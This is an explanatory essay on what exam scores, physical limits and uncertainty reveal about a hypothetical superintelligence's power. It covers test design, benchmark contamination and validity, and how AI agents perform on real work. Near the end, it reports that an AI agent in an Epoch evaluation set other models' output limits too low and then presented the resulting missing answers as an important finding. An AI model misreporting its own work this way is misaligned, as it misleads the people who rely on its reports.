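# What Exam Scores, Physical Limits and Uncertainty Say About the Power of a Superintelligence

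## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but still obeys the laws of physics. The mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965, under the name "ultraintelligent machine", and the idea is now central to arguments about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might help or harm people. Physics, missing information, hard computation and luck limit every agent, and much of the disagreement is about where those limits lie. Some writers think they are just above human ability, while others think they are so far above it that they hardly matter.

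A popular argument holds that an AI that outscores every human on an exam such as the SAT or the GRE (the American admission tests for college and graduate school) is smarter than everyone and could therefore do anything. Few people would defend the whole argument, but parts of it are common. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) charged Bostrom with assuming that great intelligence brings virtual omnipotence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom claims nothing so strong. MIRI argued that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and that an AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans. It is easy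 to show that an AI would not be omnipotent, but doing so does not refute MIRI's claim.

### Four links

Spelled out, the inference from a score to limitless power has four links:

1. A high score shows an ability.
2. The ability produces good work.
3. Good work produces the intended outcome.
4. Enough such outcomes amount to power without limit.

Power here means the ability to change the world, which is different from the ability to solve problems. Any one of the links can fail even if the others hold.

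A high test score may not show what a system can do outside the test. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool made by the hospital-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis. Bostrom, whom MIRI quotes, makes the same point about intelligence tests. He argues that if we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions.

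An AI can also have the ability to do a task and still do it poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. An AI with a perfect command of contract law will draft the wrong contract if the client mentioned their real worry only in a phone call.

Good work, in turn, may not achieve its purpose. Software is the best current example. According to Narayanan, many companies and teams now have AI write close to 100% of their code. They ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether their users are any better off. He warns against a series of such inferences, from delegating a task to automating it, then to automating a process, and so on up to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI.

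The claim also assumes that good outcomes lead to power. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. The writer Dwarkesh Patel uses him as an example in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) to argue that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. The phrase "without limit" raises a more basic problem, because a long run of successes can add up to a great deal of power but can't change the speed of light.

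Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links holds with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If we take "without limit" literally, the last factor is zero, which makes the product zero however good the exam results are. If we replace that phrase with "power greater than any human group has", the last factor may be quite high.

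A weak link in an argument can still give the conclusion some support. For example, an ability that carries over to only half of a job is still useful. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, since an AI with a mediocre SAT score could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the SAT.

### Three different conclusions

"Unlimited", "far above human" and "enough to be dangerous" are three different claims about a superintelligence's power, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

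In *Superintelligent* (2016), a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence would be bounded, meaning that it would not know everything and could not achieve every outcome. He compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect you. It is easy to prove from physics that no agent is unlimited, but that does not establish whether a superintelligence would be far more capable than humans.

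Being far above human ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for being dangerous. Chess engines play chess far better than any human and are not dangerous, while a modest edge can be enough to win. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions might suffice for a decisive advantage. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated another human group with no difference in brain design. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), though sceptical about superintelligence, also accepts that small edges matter. It estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of the games. Whether an edge is dangerous also depends on what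 the agent is trying to do, what it has access to and who is resisting it.

### Ceiling and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the best result that any agent could reach on it, given physics and the information available. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling:

headroom = ceiling − best human performance

The terms come from the debate over how far intelligence could exceed ours. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) define superintelligence more generously than most people do, as an agent that may have any amount of computing power and memory that physics allows. They do so deliberately, because a limit that holds for such an agent holds for every weaker one, including any AI that somebody might build.

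The headroom above human performance can be small for two reasons. A task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, the standard example, a competent adult never loses, and a superintelligence can't do better than that. Or a task may be so hard that nobody can do it well. When calling a fair coin before anyone tosses it, the best human is right half the time, and so is every other agent. The headroom is zero, as in tic-tac-toe, even though performance is poor. A poor human record therefore does not by itself show that a machine could do better.

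The height of the ceiling also depends on how we define the task. Yudkowsky observes that an agent that badly wanted to win a real-world game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. Within the rules, the best it can do against good play is a draw, but the ceiling is higher if the task is to get recorded as the winner, and nobody has worked out how much higher. Claims about low ceilings are therefore less secure than they look when the task is something like "win an election" and the agent may choose its means.

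Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), sorts tasks by how much headroom, or room to improve on human performance, they seem to have. She expects little where humans already get most of the value, as with the design of forks. She expects a lot where thinking time slows the work, where people use very inefficient methods (such as mental arithmetic before calculators), or where the task is competitive, so that being slightly better than the opponent always helps. In a competitive task, a machine can beat us without getting more out of the game than we did. Grace guesses that, overall, the domains that matter have a lot of headroom, "but it isn't obvious", which seems the right level of confidence to start from.

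### Laplace's intelligence

The belief in unlimited ability often rests on the idea that a good enough mind could calculate the world. Pierre-Simon Laplace described this idea in 1814, in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every object, and is vast enough to analyse it all. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson quote the passage as one reason to expect ample headroom, because if the world is that regular, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit the regularity and excel at anything.

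Laplace's intelligence, however, knows the exact state of the world and the exact laws, and can compute with them. Only the ability to compute resembles what we normally mean by intelligence. A cleverer agent might discover better laws, but it has to measure the world to learn its state, and every instrument has finite precision. In some systems, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, which is the core of Heninger and Johnson's reply. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described. He also describes it only as predicting events, and gives it no means of acting on them.

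### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data or better reasoning could remove, from aleatoric (or irreducible) uncertainty, which remains for a given agent no matter how well it reasons from what it can observe.

A coin toss shows the difference. Someone hands you a coin that is either ordinary or two-headed, and you think the two are equally likely. You toss it ten times and get all heads. An ordinary coin does that once in 1,024 tries and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the probability that yours is ordinary has dropped from 1/2 to 1/1,025, about 0.1%. A single tail would have proved it ordinary. Your uncertainty about which coin you had was epistemic, and the ten tosses removed nearly all of it.

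Now suppose you know the coin is ordinary, and you see only a blur when it is tossed. You will call the toss correctly half the time, and watching a thousand more tosses won't improve on that, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric for you.

A high-speed camera next to you films the coin as it leaves the thumb, and a connected computer works out its upward speed *v* and its rate of spin *s*. If we ignore air resistance and a hand catches the coin at the height it started from, the flight lasts 2*v*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and the coin makes 2*vs*/*g* turns. At 2.45 metres per second and 20 turns per second, the flight takes half a second and the coin turns ten times, so it lands with the same side up as at the start. The computer can therefore predict the result with a short calculation, even though the uncertainty was irreducible for you. But the measurement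 has to be accurate, because if the true speed was 5% higher, the coin made ten and a half turns and the prediction is wrong.

So a coin flip is unpredictable only relative to an agent and its instruments. A genius who sees only the blur predicts the flip no better than you do. The camera makes better predictions possible, but only once the thumb moves, because before that the machine would have to predict the person. When someone calls an outcome "inherently unpredictable", we should ask for whom, with what instruments and how far ahead. Some uncertainty may remain whatever the answers. Heninger and Johnson point to quantum effects, which set a minimum level of uncertainty for any agent in our universe.

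### Who thinks what

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh only partly holds the view that limits are real and near. He argues that thinking machines will meet physical limits and perhaps others that arise from the complexity of intelligence itself. He sees no reason to think humans are close to these limits, and little reason to think the limits are far beyond us. He argues against runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Its argument is based on the premise that prediction is the main purpose of cognition, so it is weaker for work such as proving theorems, where the difficulty isn't forecasting.

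The opposing view is that limits exist but lie far above human ability. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of their companion, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that capabilities run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that gains in intelligence may not turn directly into gains in power. They deny that these limits will stop AI near the human range. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, likewise suggests that the limits may be too remote to matter in practice.

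Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the question should be about power, not intelligence, because humans gained power through technology and accumulated knowledge while their brains stayed much the same. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and focus on preventing capability from turning into power. Their quarrel with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore mostly about the step from capability to power, whereas Walsh and Yampolskiy are arguing about where the limits are.

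As of December 2026 no AI system is a superintelligence in the sense used here, but the question has become urgent. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports that many people in and around AI safety now expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and superintelligence to follow quickly. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still holds that AI is best understood as a normal technology, unless and until something like a feedback loop of AI building better AI changes that.

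The checks below follow the chain roughly in order, starting with what an exam score measures and whether exam ability carries over to real work. Next come the physical limits on thinking, the time and materials that action takes, the limits on what any agent can infer or compute, and chaos. One check covers people and events, because so much power depends on them, and another covers the part that luck and resources play in success. Claims that AI could cause a catastrophe come last, because judging them requires all the earlier checks.

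## Reading an exam score

No AI can outscore every human on the SAT, because some people already get the top mark. The exam has one section for Reading and Writing and one for Math, each scored up to 800, for a maximum of 1600. The GRE's verbal and quantitative scores each stop at 170, and the best candidates reach that too. At most, an AI can get top marks more often than they do. Whether that shows a large ability, or any ability beyond answering exam questions, depends on how the exams work.

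### How the SAT and GRE are made

College Board, the nonprofit that owns the SAT, tries out new questions on candidates before using them for scoring. According to the *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024), each section contains four unscored trial questions, and candidates can't tell which ones they are. At least 1,000 people answer each trial question. Staff then review any question that more than 90% or fewer than 20% of them got right, and any question on which success has little to do with the total score (a correlation below 0.20). They also review questions with a wrong answer that appeals to the stronger candidates. The questions are meant to separate strong candidates from weak ones, so one that everybody can answer is nearly useless, however important the skill.

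In the live exam, every candidate starts a section with a mix of easy and hard questions, and the software then picks an easier or harder second half based on how the candidate did. College Board uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the candidate's ability on a scale from −5 to 5, and a table converts the estimate into one of 61 scores between 200 and 800. Two candidates with the same number of right answers can therefore get different scores. A candidate who gets everything right receives the top score by design.

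The GRE, which the nonprofit ETS runs, also adapts its second half to the candidate. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) describes a simpler scoring method, in which ETS counts the right answers and adjusts for the difficulty of the test version. When it set the current scale in 2011, ETS put the average at 150 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) at 8.75. The top score of 170 is therefore only 2.3 standard deviations above that average. A candidate's score also varies from one sitting to the next. If someone gets 153 on the quantitative section, ETS is 95% confident that the true score lies between 148 and 158.

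### The flat end of the scale

College Board's scoring rests on item response theory, which gives the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. The version with two parameters is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability of a right answer, exp is the exponential function and θ (theta) is the person's ability. The parameter b is the question's difficulty: someone whose ability equals b has an even chance. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance rises as ability passes b. For multiple-choice questions, College Board adds a third parameter for lucky guesses, which matters for weak candidates and hardly at all for strong ones.

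Suppose an exam has fifty questions, the number scored in the SAT's Reading and Writing section, and each question has a = 1.5 and b = 0.

| Ability θ | Expected errors in 50 | Chance of a perfect paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 9.1 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 6 | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Raising θ from 0 to 2 removes about 23 errors, while raising it from 4 to 6 removes about a tenth of an error. Yet the second step is very large in human terms. If abilities follow a bell curve and θ counts standard deviations, about one person in 30,000 is at 4 or above, and about one in a billion is at 6 or above. Nobody could reliably use exam papers to tell a person at 4 from a person at 6. Someone who thought the two levels equally likely before seeing a perfect paper should afterwards put only 53% on the higher one.

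The same perfect paper practically rules out an ability of 1, so it gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Under the formula, a perfect paper keeps getting more likely as θ rises, so the best-fitting estimate would be infinite if College Board didn't end its scale at 5.

More papers of the same kind would help only slowly, because the solver at θ = 4 makes a mistake about once in eight papers. Harder questions would work much better. If every question had b = 4, that solver would make 25 errors on average and the one at θ = 6 only 2.4. But somebody would have to write those questions and measure their difficulty, which College Board does by having people answer them. A question that almost no human can answer looks the same in the data as a badly written one, and both go to the reviewers under the 20% rule. An exam calibrated on people therefore can't distinguish between solvers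 much above the level of the best people.

### What the scores predict in people

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance outside the test. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, r, which is 0 when the score is no help and 1 when the forecast is perfect. The square of r is the share of variance explained, which is roughly how much of the difference in performance between people the score accounts for.

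In a pilot study of the digital SAT, College Board followed 1,889 students at 11 colleges through their first year. Their scores correlated with their grades at 0.39, which explains 15% of the variance. College Board's headline figure, however, is 0.57, or 32%, and the gap comes from a correction for restricted range. Colleges mostly admit people with high scores, so the low scorers who might have struggled never appear in the data, and the test looks less useful than it is. The simplest form of the correction is

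corrected r = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where u is the standard deviation of scores among everyone who takes the test, divided by the standard deviation among those whom the colleges admit. With r = 0.39, a u of 1.64 gives 0.57. (College Board uses a more elaborate version that handles several variables at once.)

The corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict performance among all candidates, not how well it sorts students a college has already admitted. It also assumes that the pattern among admitted students holds for people nobody observed. Estimates of how well tests predict job performance depend heavily on such assumptions. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated in 1998 that tests of general cognitive ability correlate with job performance at 0.51, which explains 26% of the variance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that such estimates included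 far too large a correction, because many of the underlying studies tested people already in the job and showed little sign that the range of scores had been narrowed. They estimated the correlation at 0.31, which explains about 10% of the variance.

For the GRE, a large meta-analysis by Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones (2001) found correlations with graduate-school grades of 0.34 for the verbal section and 0.32 for the quantitative section after correction, and 0.23 and 0.21 before it. ETS tells universities that the GRE is not the best indicator of how long a student will take to graduate or how often they will publish, and it lists hiring, salary and promotion decisions as inappropriate uses.

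A test score that explains only a small share of the variance in an outcome can still matter in practice. *An Updated Look at SAT Score Relationships with College Degree Completion* (Westrick, Marini and Shaw, 2022) covers 868,312 students who entered college in 2017. Those who earned a degree within four years had averaged 1188 on the SAT, and the rest had averaged 1078. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, so the scores explain only about a tenth of the variance in whether students finished in four years. But among students with an A average from high school, 37% of those who scored between 800 and 990 finished in four years, compared with 74% of those who scored 1400 or more.

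How well a test predicts later results also depends on who takes it. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (Joyce, Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) found that in a large urban system, high-school grades predicted graduation within six years four to six times as strongly as SAT scores did. In 2025, John Friedman and colleagues found the reverse at the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, a small group of very selective private colleges. According to a summary by the education funder Overdeck, having a perfect 4.0 high-school average rather than a 3.2 was associated with a difference of less than 0.1 in first-year college grades there. Restricted range may be part of the reason, since nearly everyone at these colleges had excellent high-school grades. If the SAT's predictive power varies this much between two kinds of American college, its record among people is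 weak evidence about an AI that takes it.

### Why a machine is a different case

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. College Board does not assume it even among people, so it checks whether a question is harder for one group than for equally able members of another, and discards questions with a large gap. It has no reason to include machines as one of the groups.

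The learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, turns this into a general objection. The data that justify an exam all come from human answers, so they don't guarantee that the exam is valid for a test-taker that answers questions in some other way. Roschelle compares AI models to a house painter he met who had learned physics from encyclopedias and knew a little about everything. That comparison fit the chatbots of the time better than it fits today's models. The statistical objection has held up better because it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

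An exam tests a small part of a skill, so its score is a good guide to the whole skill only if those who do well on that part also have the rest. People usually do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) mentions the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, where the problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This matters little for people, because a teenager who can solve AIME problems can also multiply two long numbers, given paper and time. A language model may solve the problems and still get the long multiplication wrong. A language model also sometimes changes its answer when a question is reworded, which nobody checks for in law candidates.

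The mismatch can make an AI's score understate its abilities as well as overstate them. The SAT doesn't test whether a candidate can work in forty languages, read a thousand pages in a minute or run as ten thousand copies, because no human candidate can.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on many exams. GPT-4 scored 710 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on math. On the GRE, it scored 169 for verbal reasoning, around the 99th percentile, but only 4 out of 6 for analytical writing, around the 54th. People with that verbal score usually write better, so the results already hinted that the model's abilities weren't related to each other the way a person's are.

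The bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise, got more attention. OpenAI put GPT-4 "around the top 10% of test takers" on a simulated version. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* traces the claim to a 2023 study led by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz. It also reports an objection from Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, that the figure seemed to come from a comparison with February candidates, many of whom are retaking the exam after failing in July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would have been at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and the 62nd among first-time takers. Among those who passed, it would have been at the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

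GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400 in all of these comparisons, and only the group it was compared with changed. A percentile depends on that group, so "better than 90% of candidates" means little until you know who the candidates were. The essays were also GPT-4's weakest part of the exam. In *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, Martínez points out that essays resemble a lawyer's daily work more closely than the rest of the exam does.

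GPT-4's SAT scores were somewhat below the maximum, but the leading models of late 2026 nearly reach it. A new model can now be far better than the last one and barely score higher. Some testers have responded with much harder questions, and others with questions that people find easy but models still sometimes get wrong.

### Questions seen in training

A language model learns from text, much of it from the web, which has many exam questions with their answers. Researchers call it contamination when test questions appear in the training data. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that OpenAI might have tested GPT-4 on material it had trained on. The programmer Horace He had found an example on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Of the site's easiest problems, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent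 ones.

How much contamination can inflate a score depends on how much of the test the model has seen. If it has seen a fraction f of the questions and gets all of those right, and it answers the others correctly with probability p, then

expected score = f + (1 − f)p

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They found 13.8% of the questions online with their answers. With f = 0.138, a model that would score 70% without contamination gets 74%. Contamination on that scale inflates a good model's score, but it can't give a weak model a top score. The true share may be larger, since a web search misses reworded copies and much of the data companies train on.

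Reddy and Karmakar also had a model reword 100 questions so that they referred to the key facts indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, mainly because rewording can make a question harder, which would lower the score even of a model that had memorised nothing. The models were also not the newest, and with so few questions one model's score could move by several points through luck. The paper's breakdown by subject implies a fall of 11.5 points, although the overall figure is 7. Another of their tests measures memory more directly. They blanked out one of the wrong answers to each question and asked the models to supply it. On average, the models' answers matched the missing text exactly in 14% of cases. Some wrong answers are guessable (the gap in 10, 20, 40 is probably 30), but it is hard to see how a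 model could guess a whole phrase that was never the right answer.

The live SAT is better protected than most tests because College Board gives each candidate a different selection of questions and works to keep them from leaking. But outsiders who want an AI's SAT score generally have to use practice papers, which are widely available online. Fresh questions would solve the contamination problem, but scores would still not distinguish among candidates at the top of the scale, and a high score would still not show that an AI has the other skills that usually accompany it in people.

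### How well researchers test the tests

AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Unlike the SAT, people designed benchmarks to test machines, and Bean and colleagues examined how well they suit that purpose. They selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models from 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed them using the same questionnaire.

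Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results. Without such tests or estimates, a paper may report that one model beats another by two points when a different sample of questions would have reversed the order. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but other researchers dispute almost half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, so they also have the problems of those exams.

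The review covers only what papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody wrote down why. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. Still, nearly half of these papers offered no evidence of validity, while College Board published a technical manual of about 200 pages to justify a test that lasts a little over two hours.

### Many tests at once

People who take AI progress seriously rarely rely on a single exam. They point to strong results in law, medicine, programming, chemistry and other fields, and argue that the breadth is the evidence. Suppose a shallow trick has an even chance of getting a model through any one exam. If the exams are unrelated, its chance of getting the model through ten is 1 in 1,024. This argument answers Bostrom's worry about a bundle of special-purpose tricks better than any single score could. Its weakness is the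 assumption that the exams are unrelated, because a trick that works on exams in general would pass all ten.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general cognitive ability. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) analysed a large set of models on 19 kinds of reasoning task. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, but it was 0.93 for two tasks about recalling items from a list and only 0.11 for the least similar pair.

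Correlations like these make an average much more informative than any one score. If k tests correlate with each other at r on average, the share of the variation in their combined score that reflects what they have in common is about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The share is 64% for one test with r = 0.64 and 97% for 19 such tests. Combining more tests mostly removes errors that affect only one of them, such as a bad answer key. If every test has leaked into the training data, or every test rewards the same exam technique, the error remains because the tests have that in common too.

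Kearns identified size as a different common element. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) tend to do better at everything. With size removed, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In a standard statistical analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in scores, and it partly tracked the number of parameters. Kearns takes this as a sign that the factor reflects size rather than an ability. That seems too strong, because larger models may be more capable across the board, in which case we would expect the factor to track size. Size also can't explain the remaining correlation of 0.48, which is substantial.

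To test whether the underlying abilities were real, Kearns used them to predict scores on a task that the analysis had left out. Each method learned from the models that scored in the lowest 80% on that task, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Kearns's method, which treats size as a cause of ability, had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Size alone did far worse, at 3.56, so a model's other scores appear to carry information that its size doesn't. All three methods made larger errors on the top models than on the weaker ones they had learned from. This is a problem for reasoning from today's scores to a superintelligence, which also requires predicting a stronger system from weaker ones.

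So a broad pattern of high scores is real evidence of broad ability, and much better evidence than an SAT result. But all 19 of Kearns's tasks are short written questions with known answers. They can't reveal a strength or weakness that appears only when the work lasts for weeks and nobody knows the answer, no matter how closely the scores agree.

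## Checking whether exam ability carries over to real work

Other people do much of the work on an exam question before a candidate reads it. They notice a problem worth solving, state it in a few lines, leave out the facts that don't matter and make sure that an answer exists. A medical licensing question, for example, describes a patient with chest pain and gives exactly the test results that settle the diagnosis. In a clinic, the patient may mention the chest pain last, and nobody has ordered the tests yet.

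Exams also leave out unclear goals. Every SAT question has a right answer, while a client who asks for "a clear chart" may not know what they want until they have seen a few drafts. An exam lasts a few hours, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next, whereas a project can last for months and depend on a decision made in the first week. Candidates work alone, but most jobs involve other people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick adds that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. An unnoticed mistake at work can also do far more harm than a lost mark in an exam, because people build on it.

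How much a system loses in the move from exams to work is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Then

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. On a 100-question exam, the two would average 99 and 99.9 marks, a difference few people would care about. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of completing a task falls to one half at roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 for the first agent and 693 for the second. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

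The 37% is no argument against long tasks in general, because it assumes that nobody checks anything. Suppose a check after each step catches a share c of the errors, never rejects good work, and is followed by another attempt whenever it catches something. If e is the error rate of a single attempt (1 − p), the chance that a finished step is wrong falls from e to

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e = 1% and c = 90%, the error rate per step after checking is about 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The agent is no cleverer than before, and apart from the checking it does only about 1% more work.

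An agent that misunderstood the goal will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its own work, so these errors are harder to catch and c is low for them. Other errors, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, can't be fixed by redoing the step.

In practice nobody knows how many steps a task has, so researchers use the time it would take a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. o3, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If errors came at a constant rate, a model with a 110-minute horizon would finish 17-minute tasks 90% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about a minute and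 a half.

OpenAI's coding agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but their success rate falls much more slowly than a constant error rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the agents finished tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. In March, the two figures were 23% and 13%, while a constant error rate would have reduced 23% to about 5%.

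One explanation is that the agents catch and repair many of their own errors. Another is that researchers hand over a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling since March may not be purely a gain in ability.

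The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that serves finished models to users. People also still direct much of the work. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, uses that term for a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

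### Where the work lags behind the scores

A model that answers an easy question correctly once may not do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right 89% of the time, so compounding alone could account for most of the fall.

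Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with just over 92%. Among twelve representative models, the share of families that a model could solve given several tries ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown the models as nearly equal. The share that a model solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

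The 85.8% doesn't measure how dependable the best models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for an agent that works with text and code.

Medicine allows a more direct comparison between exams and work. Alaa and colleagues (2025) used real clinical data to examine popular medical benchmarks, many of them made up of licensing-exam questions, and found significant gaps in their construct validity (whether they measure what they are meant to measure). The study was a proof of concept, so it is better evidence that exam scores can mislead about clinical work than of how much they mislead. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *Gold vs. Translation*, and their own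 findings suggest when scores do carry over. They ranked 29 models by their scores on machine-translated versions of MMLU, and again by their scores on tests written by people in Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement between the rankings was as high as 0.89 (1 would be perfect) for tests based on a school curriculum, but only 0.51 for a test of facts about Sweden. So even between two written tests, scores carry over well only if the tests cover similar material.

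Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against the standards they apply to employees. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

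In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up would have learned something false, and the agent would probably have missed the error if it had checked its own work.

A month later Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in a single try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops every task the models master, they will always fail the test, so the number of dropped tasks is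 more informative than the failures.

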